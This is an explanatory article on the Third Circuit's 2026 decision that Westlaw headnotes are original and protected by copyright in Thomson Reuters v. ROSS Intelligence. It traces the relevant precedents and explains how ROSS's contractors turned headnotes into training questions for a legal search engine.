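# The Third Circuit's ruling that Westlaw headnotes are original and protected by copyright

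## Headnotes, the rules of copyright and what ROSS copied

On September 29, 2026, the United States Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Westlaw's headnotes are original enough to be protected by copyright. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of single points of law that appear above court opinions. Judges Luis Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove affirmed partial summary judgment for Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search engine on material drawn from the headnotes. The panel rejected ROSS's fair use defense.

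In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025), Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as trial judge in Delaware, granted summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give when the parties have no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. Parts of the case still awaited trial, so ROSS brought an interlocutory appeal, which puts specified questions to a higher court before the trial court has finished. The Third Circuit affirmed. *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, from the legal news service Law360, reported the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Three days later the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit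 for authors who want their work to circulate widely, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be worded in only one or a few ways.

### How West's editors write a headnote

West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters, began as one of the private firms that printed American court decisions when there were few official reporters. Anyone may reprint the decisions, but West adds its own material to them. Its attorney-editors write headnotes for the points of law in an opinion and file each one under a topic in the Key Number System, the company's index of legal subjects. On Westlaw, clicking a headnote opens the passage it is based on, and clicking the key number lists other cases that make the same point.

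Montgomery-Reeves describes the precise guidelines that the editors follow. Each headnote should cover a point of law, not a statement of fact or the court's reasoning. It should be clear and concise, include only the facts essential to the holding or contention, and where possible stay within 800 characters, or about 130 words. Accuracy matters most, so editors generally "follow the court's language." But each headnote must also include enough context to make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion at hand.

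Those last two instructions often conflict. A sentence in the middle of an opinion often depends on names, facts and definitions from several pages earlier, so readers may not understand it if an editor copies it unchanged. To fix that, the editor has to add or change words. Each side in the lawsuit based its case on one of the two instructions.

In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) stressed that the guidelines let editors decide how many headnotes an opinion gets, if any, which points and facts to include, how to word them, which passage to link and which key number to assign. It added that its competitor Lexis writes different headnotes and words them differently. ROSS Intelligence had already argued in its opening brief, *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025), that West trains its editors to keep to the judge's words and to depart from them only for clarity. ROSS also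 argued that the first rule of the manual forbids independent thought or judgment, and that any creativity in a headnote belongs to the judge.

The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters AI Training Copyright* (2026) that, at the hearing on June 11, 2026, the panel discussed how some headnotes are direct quotations while others use ellipses, drop citations or condense several sentences into one.

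The headnotes at issue are under seal, so Bibas made one up to show how a headnote relates to its source. He took a sentence from *Feist*, the Supreme Court's leading decision on originality, which defines an original work as one that its author created independently, "as opposed to copied from other works," and that has "at least some minimal degree of creativity." His imitation headnote cuts the sentence from 37 words to 18. It drops the aside about copying, turns "possesses at least some" into "has some," and keeps most of the rest. The parties were fighting over roughly whether edits of that size amount to authorship, although a real headnote may be closer to its source or further from it.

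### The legal terms

Copyright protects only original work. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021), in the manual its examiners use, follows *Feist* in treating a work as original if the author created it independently and it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. Independent creation means only that the author did not copy. Two people who write the same poem without knowing of each other can both register it. The creativity threshold is "extremely low," and most works pass it easily. An alphabetical list of a college's graduating class, with telephone numbers and email addresses, fails because the selection and order are obvious, no matter how much labor went into it.

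Copyright protects only the expression in an original work, meaning the way its author put something, and never the idea, fact or rule expressed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book that explains a new system for processing food. The book's author can stop others from copying the text and illustrations, but not from using the system or describing it in their own words. Likewise, the first person to state a rule of law well does not own the rule.

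The merger doctrine applies when an idea can be expressed in only one way, or in so few ways that a copyright in the words would amount to a copyright in the idea. Copyright then does not protect the words. *Are Recipes and Cookbooks Protected by Copyright?*, by the industry group Copyright Alliance, gives the example of a recipe's list of ingredients. There are very few ways to write that a dish needs two eggs and a cup of flour, so a copyright in the list would come close to a copyright in the dish.

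Merger is a separate question from originality, and an original text can still lose protection because of it. A text is original if its writer composed it and made some small creative choice along the way. Merger applies when an idea can be worded in so few ways that protecting those wordings would keep other people from expressing it. Suppose an editor, without copying anyone, writes a sentence stating a rule that has only three or four workable wordings. The sentence is original, but if that editor could own it and the next few writers could own the remaining versions, nobody after them could state the rule at all. A text can also lack originality when merger doesn't apply. Someone who copies out a page of an old novel has no claim to originality, however many other ways there were to tell the story.

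A text can also be denied protection on both grounds, as the recipe is. The Copyright Alliance attributes the ingredient list's lack of protection to merger, while the U.S. Copyright Office finds too little authorship in it. For example, the Office would refuse to register a Caesar dressing recipe with eleven ingredients and three brief instructions.

Judge Bibas considered originality when he asked whether Thomson Reuters had a valid copyright, and merger later, among ROSS Intelligence's defenses. ROSS made its merger point as part of its argument that headnotes are not original, saying that "there are only so many ways to accurately say what the law is." That point would be just as strong if every headnote were original, so a court that finds the headnotes creative has not yet answered it.

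The government edicts doctrine comes from a different concern, that no one should own the law. Under copyright law, judges and legislators cannot be considered authors of what they write in their official work. Anyone may therefore photocopy a city's parking ordinance and sell the copies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the doctrine also covers a headnote or syllabus that a judge writes as a judge, even though neither has legal force. It does not cover a headnote that a private person writes about the same opinion, and the Office may register that headnote if it contains enough original authorship.

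So the test is who wrote the text and in what capacity. West's editors are private employees, so the doctrine does not by itself deny copyright to their work. It does bar copyright in the judge's own sentences, and Thomson Reuters disclaims any copyright in work that federal officers and employees wrote as part of their duties. The hard cases are headnotes that are mostly a judge's sentence with some changes by an editor.

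A copyright can also be valid but weak. Lawyers call it thin when only near-identical copying infringes it, often because the owner did little more than choose and order material that anyone may use. Bibas (2023) gave the example of a collection of state legal forms in an earlier ruling in the same case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The forms were in the public domain, so the compiler owned only their selection and arrangement. A competitor copied 61% of them without infringing because its selection was different. In his 2025 opinion, Bibas explained that the less protectable expression a work contains, the more closely a copy must resemble it to infringe.

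### The search engine and the Bulk Memos

ROSS began with three University of Toronto students who entered an IBM competition in 2014. Teams had to apply Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, to a data problem in some industry. The students chose legal research, came second, and founded a company to pursue the idea.

ROSS wanted lawyers to search by typing questions in ordinary English instead of keywords. The engine would return passages from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions, ranked by how well they answered the question. According to ROSS Intelligence, an ordinary keyword search first pulled candidate passages, and a trained model then ranked them.

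The keyword search needed no training, but the ranking model had to learn what makes a passage a good answer. For that, ROSS needed many questions with already graded answers, which opinions alone do not contain. Westlaw had something close, since every headnote pairs a short statement of law with the passage that supports it. ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

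ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal research contractor, to write the training material. ROSS says it paid $1 million for 25,000 questions and between 100,000 and 150,000 answers, about 50,000 pages. The parties call this material the Bulk Memos. Each memo had one question a lawyer might ask and four to six passages quoted from opinions. One memo's question was, "Is it necessary to establish a fiduciary relationship for a claim of accounting?"

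LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, had to find thousands of such questions quickly, and one witness called the headnotes "an easy way" to frame them. Thomson Reuters reproduces parts of the contractors' instructions. Project staff went through the Key Number System topic by topic, assigned key numbers to individual employees, and planned a memo for each unique headnote. One guide gives the example of a heading under forgery with 293 unique headnotes, which should produce 293 memos.

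The next step was to turn the headnote into a question. In the guide's example, a headnote on lost property, "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done," becomes a question asking whether abandonment of property under Nevada law may be inferred from acts done. The idea is unchanged and the wording is nearly the same. For a time, the contractors also used a bot to scrape text from Westlaw.

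Some evidence in the record suggests that the lawyers did more than transcribe headnotes. Bibas notes that the guide told them not to just copy and paste headnotes into their questions. According to his 2023 opinion, Thomson Reuters argued in the trial court that the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end, while ROSS said the headnotes had influenced questions that lawyers then drafted themselves. The Nevada example favors Thomson Reuters, but it is a single example chosen by a party to the lawsuit, and the 25,000 memos may vary.

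For the answers, LegalEase graded each passage by how fully it responded to the question:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Great | completely responsive |
| Good | mostly responsive |
| Topical | somewhat responsive |
| Irrelevant | not responsive |

Each memo needed at least one passage of every grade, including poor answers, because a model trained only on good answers can't learn to tell them from bad ones. The "great" passages were most often those that West's editors had linked to the headnote behind the question. The contractors relied on the editors' decisions about both how to state the point and where in the opinion to find it, though the argument over originality on appeal centered on the headnotes.

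According to ROSS Intelligence, the company next stripped common words such as "is" and "of" from the memos and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim." It then computed 27 numerical features describing a question, a passage and the relationship between them. Each passage also got a label from 0 to 3 for its grade. ROSS trained LambdaMART, an open-source ranking model, on these numbers until it could rank passages for new questions. ROSS's lawyer told the trial court that the company had used 80% of the memos for this initial training and 20% to validate the results.

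The finished engine returned only passages that judges had already written and was not generative AI. Bibas found it undisputed that the engine did not show users headnotes. ROSS maintains that the model did not retain the memos' wording either. Thomson Reuters complained of earlier copying, when the contractors turned headnotes into questions and when ROSS copied the memos onto its own servers and computers to process them.

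Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and Judge Bibas eventually found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes, a small part of what Thomson Reuters said it had taken. On appeal to the Third Circuit, ROSS no longer contested that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied Westlaw headnotes, or that their conduct counted as its own. It argued instead that Thomson Reuters had never held a valid copyright in the headnotes, because the words and the law in them came from judges.

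## Who owns the notes around a court opinion: Supreme Court cases from 1834 to 2020

ROSS drew on the government edicts doctrine when it argued that the headnotes' words and law came from judges. The Supreme Court developed that doctrine in three nineteenth-century lawsuits over reprinted court decisions and restated it in a 2020 case. On appeal, ROSS cited all four cases, and Thomson Reuters cited all but the oldest.

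### Opinions and judges' summaries: *Wheaton* and *Banks*

The oldest of these U.S. Supreme Court cases is *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834). Henry Wheaton reported the Court's decisions from 1816 to 1827 and published them in twelve volumes, adding his own marginal notes and summaries of the lawyers' arguments. Richard Peters, who succeeded him as reporter, then published a cheaper set, *Condensed Reports*, that included all the cases from Wheaton's first volume, and the owners of Wheaton's copyrights sued.

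Most of the opinion deals with other questions. The Court held that authors have no common-law right to stop people from reprinting a published book, so Wheaton had to rely on the copyright statute. It sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had taken the steps the statute required, such as printing a notice in a newspaper and delivering a copy to the Secretary of State. The rule about opinions appears in a remark at the end, which gives no reason for it. The justices agreed unanimously that no reporter could have a copyright in their written opinions, and that they could not give him one.

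The opinion also left unclear whether Wheaton could own his notes. The Court's later decision on that question, *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), includes two conflicting accounts. Peters, who was both the defendant and the case's official reporter, wrote in a footnote that he had heard the Court never considered whether an official reporter's volumes could have copyright. But Justice Joseph Story, who had been on the Court at the time, wrote in 1839 that the justices had little doubt about Wheaton's copyright in his notes. He added that a jury trial would have been pointless if Wheaton could own nothing in the volumes.

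The U.S. Supreme Court gave its reasons for the rule about opinions in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888). Ohio law required the state's court reporter to secure a copyright in each volume of reports for the state's use. Banks & Brothers, the publisher with the exclusive right to print the reports, sued G. L. Manchester for reprinting Ohio decisions in a law journal. Ohio's judges had written the opinions, the statement of each case, and the syllabus, a summary of the points of law much like a headnote.

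Justice Samuel Blatchford held for the Court that the reporter was not the author of any of this, so he had no copyright to pass on to Ohio. The judges had no copyright either, because the public paid their salaries and their whole work as judges was "the authentic exposition and interpretation of the law," which anyone could publish. That included the syllabus as well as the opinion, because a judge had written both.

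### A reporter's own headnotes: *Callaghan*

Blatchford also wrote the opinion in *Callaghan* a month later, but in that case the reporter had written the headnotes himself. Norman Freeman, the official reporter of the Illinois Supreme Court, prepared volumes 32 to 46 of the *Illinois Reports* in the 1860s. Each case had a headnote, and many had a statement of the facts. The publisher Eugene Myers bought Freeman's rights, at first with a partner. In 1877, after talks with Myers about a purchase failed, the rival firm Callaghan & Co. began to publish its own edition.

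Callaghan & Co. admitted that it had taken the judges' opinions from Freeman's books. It insisted that its editors had written new headnotes, and that the few resembling Freeman's did so only because both sets were based on the same opinions. The trial court found that the firm had used Freeman's headnotes, fact statements and summaries of argument, and ordered it to pay $11,760.19 in profits. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the firm had infringed, but held the copyright in volume 32 invalid because Freeman's publishers had deposited their copy with the court clerk fifteen days late.

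The firm also argued, much more broadly, that nobody could own any part of the volumes. It said that the reports were part of the law of Illinois and that Freeman was a sworn public officer. The state bought 553 copies of each volume at $6 apiece, which the firm considered a salary. The firm concluded that his work belonged to the public, just as the judges' work did.

Blatchford answered that the reporter's salary made no difference. He found "no ground of public policy" for denying a reporter copyright in "the matter which is the result of his intellectual labor," unless a statute forbade it, and Illinois had no such statute. He adopted Story's account of *Wheaton* and listed what a reporter could own, including the headnotes, the statements of facts and the index. He added that a volume with only the opinions would be "comparatively valueless to any one."

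One phrase in the opinion may narrow the holding. Blatchford credited the reporter with everything in the volumes except "the opinions of the court and what is contained in those opinions." He may have meant only the statement of facts, which he had just mentioned sometimes appears inside an opinion. Taken literally, though, the exception would also cover a headnote that an editor copies verbatim from an opinion.

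### Annotations written for a legislature: *Georgia*

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Court ruled five to four that the annotations in Georgia's official code could not be copyrighted, even though a private company had written them. The annotations are printed beneath the state's statutes and include summaries of court decisions that interpret those statutes. A division of the legal publisher LexisNexis wrote them under a contract with the state's Code Revision Commission, whose members were mostly legislators. The contract treated the annotations as work made for hire, which made the commission their author in law. Georgia sued after Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, posted the annotated code.

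The annotations had no legal force, and Georgia argued that this set them apart from the statutes. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that test and used another, which the American National Standards Institute (2025) quotes in a brief filed jointly with six standards organizations in support of Thomson Reuters. Courts ask only whether the author is a judge or legislator and produced the work in the course of judicial or legislative duties. The commission worked as an arm of the legislature, and preparing annotations was part of its legislative work, so the annotations were in the public domain.

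Roberts also reconciled this with *Callaghan*. He wrote that Freeman's headnotes and syllabi "mirrored the judge-made materials" in *Banks*, but that Freeman "had no authority to speak with the force of law." By "mirrored," Roberts meant that the two sets of material were the same kind. He was not considering headnotes that repeat a judge's wording.

Under Roberts's test, West's privately employed editors have an even stronger claim to copyright than Freeman, who held a state office and had taken an oath. No court or legislature is the legal author of what the editors write, so the doctrine does not bar copyright in their headnotes.

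### How the two sides used the cases

Thomson Reuters treated the question as settled in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). It argued that *Banks* stops judges from owning their opinions and that *Callaghan* lets other people own headnotes about those opinions. It accused ROSS of asking the Third Circuit to disregard a century of precedent, and said the Supreme Court had upheld copyright in headnotes "as recently as 2020."

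That last claim goes too far, because nobody in the *Georgia* case was suing over headnotes. The majority was describing the Court's 1888 decision in *Callaghan*, and the dissenters were not deciding anything when they remarked that "all agree" on headnotes. Neither passage adds a new holding to *Callaghan*, but both are good evidence of how today's justices understand it, and a lower court would be unwise to ignore them.

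Thomson Reuters also cited lower courts that had treated headnotes as protected, starting with an 1897 decision in which the Second Circuit said that a reporter could acquire a valid copyright in them. Some of its later examples are weaker because the courts did not have to decide the question. In a 1986 case brought by West, Mead Data Central, the company behind Lexis, conceded that West's headnotes merited protection. In a 1994 case in Georgia, the parties agreed on the point. Those concessions suggest that West's rivals did not think the question was worth contesting.

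Standards organizations joined in because a broad rule that no one may own legal text could cost them a great deal. They write technical rules on matters such as wiring and plumbing, which governments often adopt as law, and they fund the work by selling copies. One of them, ASTM, gets about 70% of its revenue that way. The American National Standards Institute argued that ROSS had turned a rule about authors into one about subject matter that would leave any discussion of a court decision without copyright. It cited two federal trial courts that, after *Georgia*, had refused to extend the doctrine to works by private standards bodies.

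ROSS Intelligence started from a different sentence in *Georgia*, where Roberts called "no one can own the law" the "animating principle" behind the rule. According to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*, several outside groups relied on the same words in their briefs. ROSS combined that principle with *Wheaton* to argue that if judges cannot give a reporter copyright in their opinions, a reporter surely cannot take their sentences and claim the copyright for himself.

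ROSS argued against Thomson Reuters' position with the example of a law clerk who copies a line from an opinion, "summary judgment is a lethal weapon," into a memo for a judge. West has also made the line a headnote. According to ROSS, West's theory would make it infringement to copy the line from the headnote, but not from the opinion just below it. Ross Intelligence's *Supplemental Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2026) described headnotes as sentences from publicly owned opinions that West had put behind a paywall.

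ROSS's best example works well for headnotes that repeat a judge's words exactly. The judge is still the author of those words after West reprints them, and *Wheaton* and *Banks* leave them free to copy. But Judge Bibas had left verbatim headnotes out of his ruling, so the appeal did not cover them.

ROSS's argument is weaker for headnotes that an editor has reworded. Roberts said that no one can own the law, but he applied that principle through the word "author" in the copyright statute. ROSS quoted the principle and gave much less attention to the rule that follows from it. Its opening brief also gave *Callaghan* only one sentence, which accepted that reporters' "explanatory materials" can have copyright but didn't mention that those in *Callaghan* included headnotes. The American National Standards Institute joked that ROSS had demonstrated the skill that goes into a headnote by condensing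 the case to a sentence.

Thomson Reuters answered the charge that it was trying to own the law by saying that ROSS already had a collection of judicial opinions and could have written its own training questions from them. Thomson Reuters claimed only what its editors had added, and anyone could still copy a rule from the opinion or describe it in their own words. This answers the concern about access to opinions better than it answers ROSS's merger argument.

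The two sides repeated much of this at the hearing in June 2026. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross appeal* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, said an editor cannot gain a copyright just by identifying or restating a legal proposition from an opinion. Otherwise, he warned, parts of the law would leave the public domain. Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, said the Supreme Court had long distinguished "between the work of people writing about law, and the law itself."

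Both lawyers could be right, because a legal proposition is different from an editor's wording of it. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025) argued on ROSS's side that the holdings in judicial opinions are not copyrightable, but Thomson Reuters did not claim to own any holding. ROSS came closer to the real dispute when it asked the Third Circuit whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" can have copyright. Under the edicts cases, a quote cannot. Those cases establish only that an editor who is not a judge or legislator may be the author of a paraphrase, and the editor must still have added enough to qualify as its author.

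*Callaghan* does not settle how much originality a headnote needs to be protected. Myers sued over whole volumes, and his opponents argued that nothing in them could be private property. Blatchford had to decide whether a reporter could own his share of a book. He did not have to compare a single headnote with its opinion and decide whether the differences were creative. His phrase "intellectual labor" could mean original thought or skilled effort, and skilled effort alone is no longer enough under the test the Court set out in *Feist* in 1991.

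His list of what a reporter could own is also a poor guide to what would pass that test, because it includes "the numbering and paging of the volumes." Callaghan & Co.'s lawyer had objected that printers had numbered pages in order ever since the invention of printing, which would have been a strong argument under a test that requires some creativity. Headnotes usually take far more thought than page numbers, but a headnote that changes two words of a judge's sentence may take very little, and the Court did not address in its 1888 opinion whether changing two words would be enough.

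## Work that failed the originality test: Feist, Matthew Bender and Southco

The Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* that hard work alone cannot earn a copyright. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1991), joined by seven other justices, ruled against a telephone company that had compiled a directory. Appeals courts later applied her originality test to the details West adds to court opinions and to a manufacturer's part numbers, and the companies claiming copyright lost those cases too. ROSS argued that headnotes should fail for much the same reasons.

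### Telephone listings: *Feist*

Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in northwest Kansas, published a directory every year because state rules required it. The white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers by surname, with their towns and telephone numbers. Feist Publications, which made directories for larger areas, asked eleven phone companies for permission to use their listings, and only Rural refused.

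Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Its staff checked several thousand of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 entries in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had included to catch copying.

Rural won in the lower courts, where it argued that Feist should have gone door to door or telephoned people to collect the information itself. O'Connor rejected this argument and the theory behind it, which lawyers called "sweat of the brow." In 1922 the Second Circuit had reasoned that a man who walks through a town writing down each inhabitant's name, occupation and street number becomes the author of that material. Anyone else who wanted the same list had to collect the information themselves. O'Connor objected that this let compilers own facts.

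Justice O'Connor wrote in Feist that nobody is the author of a fact, because the first person to report it has only discovered it. Census takers, for example, do not create the population figures they collect. She also traced the originality requirement to the Constitution, which allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors." Congress therefore cannot easily bring back copyright for labor alone by changing the statute.

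A compiler can still be an author by choosing which facts to include and how to arrange them, but the choices must be the compiler's own and show a little creativity. Rural's choices failed this test because it printed only the most basic information about everyone who applied for a telephone, and state law may have required even that. O'Connor called the alphabetical order "practically inevitable." She could not imagine a work more likely to fail, so the result is of little help in deciding closer cases.

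The part of her opinion about facts that an author puts into words helps Thomson Reuters more. If a compiler "clothes facts with an original collocation of words," copyright may protect the words, but anyone may copy the facts. O'Connor gave the example of President Gerald Ford, who could stop others from copying the descriptions of public figures in his autobiography but not from repeating the history in it.

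ROSS relied on a different line, that facts "do not become original through association," and said that headnotes "parrot" judicial opinions as best they can. Practice Source reports that three law professors, Brian Frye, Jess Miers and Matt Blaszczyk, went further and argued that headnotes consist entirely of uncopyrightable facts about opinions. Under *Feist*, however, a sentence reporting a fact can be original even though the fact is not. It may well be a fact that a court held a landlord liable, and the professors' argument leaves everyone free to report that holding, but it doesn't show that they may use West's sentence to do it.

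In a brief supporting ROSS, the copyright lawyer Heather Meeker (2025) argued more directly that headnotes lack a sufficient creative spark. To answer her, Thomson Reuters has to point to something creative in the headnotes, because the time its editors spend on them is not enough.

After *Feist*, companies had a strong reason to describe their labor as a series of choices. In *No "Sweat"?* (1992), the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg wrote that copyright in works with little authorship essentially protects the labor and resources invested in them, and that claims about a compiler's personal selection and arrangement are often a pretext. This is a reason to treat Thomson Reuters' list of its editors' decisions with care, because an editor may make many decisions without any of them making a particular headnote creative.

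### West's additions to opinions: *Matthew Bender*

In *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co.* (1998), the Second Circuit considered some of West's editorial decisions, but headnotes were not in dispute. HyperLaw, which sold court opinions on CD-ROM, wanted to copy opinions from West's books after removing the headnotes, key numbers and syllabi, and it asked for a ruling that West had no copyright in what remained. Judge Dennis Jacobs described headnotes as one of West's "independently composed features".

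West claimed copyright in four other kinds of changes:

| Change | Example | Why the court found no creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Case captions | Shortening the parties' names; changing "filed" to "decided" | Routine choices about basic information |
| Lawyers' details | Adding names, firms and cities | Typical information that most courts already provide |
| Later history | Noting that a court denied a rehearing | Few options, and the court's own action usually settles the choice |
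| Citations | Adding a citation to a second set of reports | Legal convention, or a choice between two options |

Jacobs took creativity in selecting or arranging facts to mean making "non-obvious choices from among more than a few options." He considered how many options an editor had, whether outside pressures ruled some out, and whether others had made the same choice so often that it was routine. He contrasted West's changes with a newspaper form for comparing baseball pitchers. Its author had chosen nine statistics from scores of possibilities, which allowed thousands of combinations.

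West's later-history notes show how outside pressures can leave an editor with almost nothing to decide. West pointed to a case in which the Ninth Circuit had heavily amended an opinion and two groups of judges had dissented from the refusal to rehear it. West reprinted the whole opinion with the changes and put the order and the dissents at the end, just as the Ninth Circuit had done.

Jacobs also worried about what a win for West would leave for competitors. West named only the lawyers who had argued a Supreme Court case, while a rival publication also named those who had worked on the briefs, along with their firms. If each publisher owned its format, a third would struggle to find a useful one. Jacobs thought the citations raised the closest question, but he had the same worry about them, because a competitor could hardly produce a useful case report without many of the citations West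 had added. This concern resembles merger, although Jacobs declined to apply that doctrine.

Even so, Jacobs found one creative choice in West's citation rules. When a judge mentioned a case without citing it, West's editors added the citation unless the case was on a list of 300 famous names. Someone had to judge which cases an ordinary lawyer would recognize, and Jacobs called the list "undeniably creative, but minor." The list wasn't enough to support West's claim, since West had no evidence of how often it affected the opinions HyperLaw wanted to copy. But his comment suggests that a judgment about what readers already know can count as creative, and headnote editors make similar judgments when they decide how much context to add.

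ROSS compared headnotes to the additions that failed in *Matthew Bender*. It argued that industry convention dictates headnotes too, and that West's instruction to follow the court's words leaves no room for originality. Jacobs had similarly written that anyone editing opinions for legal research has to be so faithful to the text that "the creative is the enemy of the true."

Headnotes are only partly comparable to West's additions in *Matthew Bender*. Both must be accurate, and a headnote that changes the law is useless. But the additions were names, dates and citations, which are facts. A headnote is a sentence or two of prose, and there are usually more ways to write one accurately than to report that a court denied a rehearing. Jacobs added that accuracy does not always rule out creativity. A scholar who reconstructs missing parts of an ancient document by educated guesswork is trying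 to be accurate, but the work may be highly creative.

*Matthew Bender* also supports ROSS less than West's defeat suggests. The Second Circuit treated originality as a question for the trial judge, who had ruled against West, and asked only whether his finding was clearly wrong. Under that standard, it might have upheld the opposite finding, that West's citation changes were creative. Its decisions also do not bind the Third Circuit.

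Judge Robert Sweet, who dissented, thought the majority had set the standard too high. He pointed out that federal judges publish their opinions without West's changes, so those changes could hardly be inevitable. He also objected to judging each change separately. Hamlet's soliloquy is original even though nobody owns its individual words. Sweet would have given West a thin copyright, enough to stop HyperLaw from copying its reports word for word.

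His objection matters for headnotes too. Each decision behind a headnote can look trivial alone, even if the finished text would pass O'Connor's "extremely low" threshold. But a hundred routine decisions do not necessarily add up to a creative one, and Jacobs thought West's citations reflected only routine decisions.

### Part numbers: *Southco*

The Third Circuit's own leading decision, Southco, concerned part numbers for screws. Southco made latches, rivets and captive screws. A captive screw stays in a panel when someone takes the panel off. Southco gave each screw a nine-digit number, such as 47-10-202-10, whose digits stood for features like thread size, material and finish. A customer who knew the code could read a screw's features from its number, or work out the number of the screw they needed.

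Kanebridge sold cheaper equivalents of Southco's screws and printed both companies' part numbers side by side in comparison charts to show customers which screws matched. Southco sued over 51 of its numbers. It lost before one Third Circuit panel in 2001 and won before another in 2003. The full court then reheard the case.

In *Southco, Inc. v. Kanebridge Corporation*, Judge Samuel Alito (2004) held that Southco's part numbers were not original. Eleven of the thirteen judges agreed with that part of the ruling. Alito reasoned that once Southco had its code, each screw could have only one correct number. Suppose the code marks aluminum with a 1. An employee who used 13 instead, because aluminum is element 13 in the periodic table, would be creative but would only confuse customers.

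Southco's best evidence came from Robert Bisbing, a retired engineer who had designed the numbers for a new class of screws with 405 variations. He had decided, for example, that the fifth digit would show the thread size. Alito accepted that this took thought, but said the thought went into the system. Southco had conceded that anyone could use the system, and it claimed copyright only in the numbers.

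Southco also compared its numbers with a photograph of Oscar Wilde that the Supreme Court had protected in 1884. The photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the clothes and lighting before the camera mechanically recorded the scene, much as Southco had designed a code before applying it. Alito rejected the comparison, writing that a portrait photographer may follow conventional principles of composition, but those are "not at all like the fixed rules of the Southco system."

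A work written under rules, such as a sonnet, can still be original if the rules leave enough for the writer to decide. Employees who apply Southco's code correctly to the same screw will always get the same number. West's manual leaves its editors more choice, because it tells them to find the "most important points" and the essential facts without saying what those are. Two editors following it could easily write different headnotes for the same opinion. The 800-character limit applies only where possible and does not determine what a headnote says. The instruction to follow the court's language is the most like Southco's code, but it applies only "generally", and editors can depart from it when a reader needs more context.

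*Southco* could still hurt Thomson Reuters. Under Alito's reasoning, West cannot prove that its headnotes are original by citing the thought that went into its manual, just as Southco could not rely on the design of its code. Only the decisions left to the editor count. A company that wants consistent headnotes will write detailed rules, which leave its editors fewer decisions to make.

Two of Alito's colleagues wrote separately because they thought that choices in designing the code should count toward originality. Judge Edward Becker agreed that Southco had made choices, but he thought that customers' needs and industry standards had determined the important ones and that the rest were arbitrary. Judge Jane Roth dissented, writing that Southco could have used letters or a longer number and that even such mundane choices met *Feist*'s low standard. She cited a 1997 decision that protected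 a catalog of dental procedures and their code numbers. Becker replied that dental procedures, unlike screw lengths, do not come already sorted, so creating the catalog required deciding how the procedures were related.

Becker's distinction helps West because the parts of an opinion are less obvious than the length of a screw. An opinion usually is not divided into short, self-contained points of law, so someone has to decide where one point ends and the next begins.

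Because the full court decided *Southco*, three-judge panels, including the one in ROSS's case, must follow it. But Alito limited the decision to Southco's part numbers and expressed no view on other kinds of work, so a panel can distinguish headnotes without contradicting him. The full court is freer to revise its own precedent. According to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, ROSS has asked the full court to reconsider the headnotes ruling, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

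### Applying the test to a headnote

In all three cases, the judges asked whether the author had made real choices or something else had determined the result. The custom of alphabetical order and perhaps state law determined Rural's listings. Legal convention and the need for accuracy determined most of West's additions, and Southco's numbering code determined its part numbers. Writing a headnote involves several decisions, and an editor has more freedom in some than in others.

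A long opinion may contain dozens of statements of law, many of them familiar rules. An editor must decide which are worth a headnote, and reasonable editors will disagree. That choice resembles the pitching form more than the telephone directory. But in a two-page opinion that decides a single question, the choice is almost as inevitable as alphabetical order in a directory.

Creativity in choosing which points to cover also belongs mainly to the whole set of headnotes on an opinion. It gives less support to the originality of a single headnote, because a reader can see the choice only by comparing the set with the opinion. ROSS's contractors worked through legal topics and wrote questions from individual headnotes, so the originality of each headnote's text matters more to this dispute.

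An editor deciding how many headnotes to write may put a rule and its exception in one headnote or give each its own. This choice can affect how easily lawyers find the exception. But there are often only two or three sensible ways to divide a passage, which Jacobs considered too few to show creativity. The character limit may also lead the editor to split a long passage. The number of headnotes is therefore weak evidence of creativity unless the opinion is long and complicated.

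The editor of a headnote chooses which facts to include. Suppose a tenant slipped on icy steps at night, and the court held that her landlord was not liable because he had not known about the ice. The headnote must mention the landlord's ignorance, since the holding depends on it. The editor can then choose whether to mention the ice, the steps or the darkness, or to write more generally about a dangerous condition in a shared part of a building. Those choices affect how broad the rule seems and which lawyers will think it applies to their cases.

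ROSS could answer that the law determines which facts are essential. Jacobs made a similar point about dates and parties' names, whose inclusion was "a function of their importance, not West's judgment." But every case has parties and a date, so nobody has to think about whether to include them, whereas lawyers regularly argue about which facts matter to a holding. The choice of facts is good evidence of creativity when the opinion leaves the scope of its rule unclear, but much weaker evidence when the judge has already listed the facts that matter.

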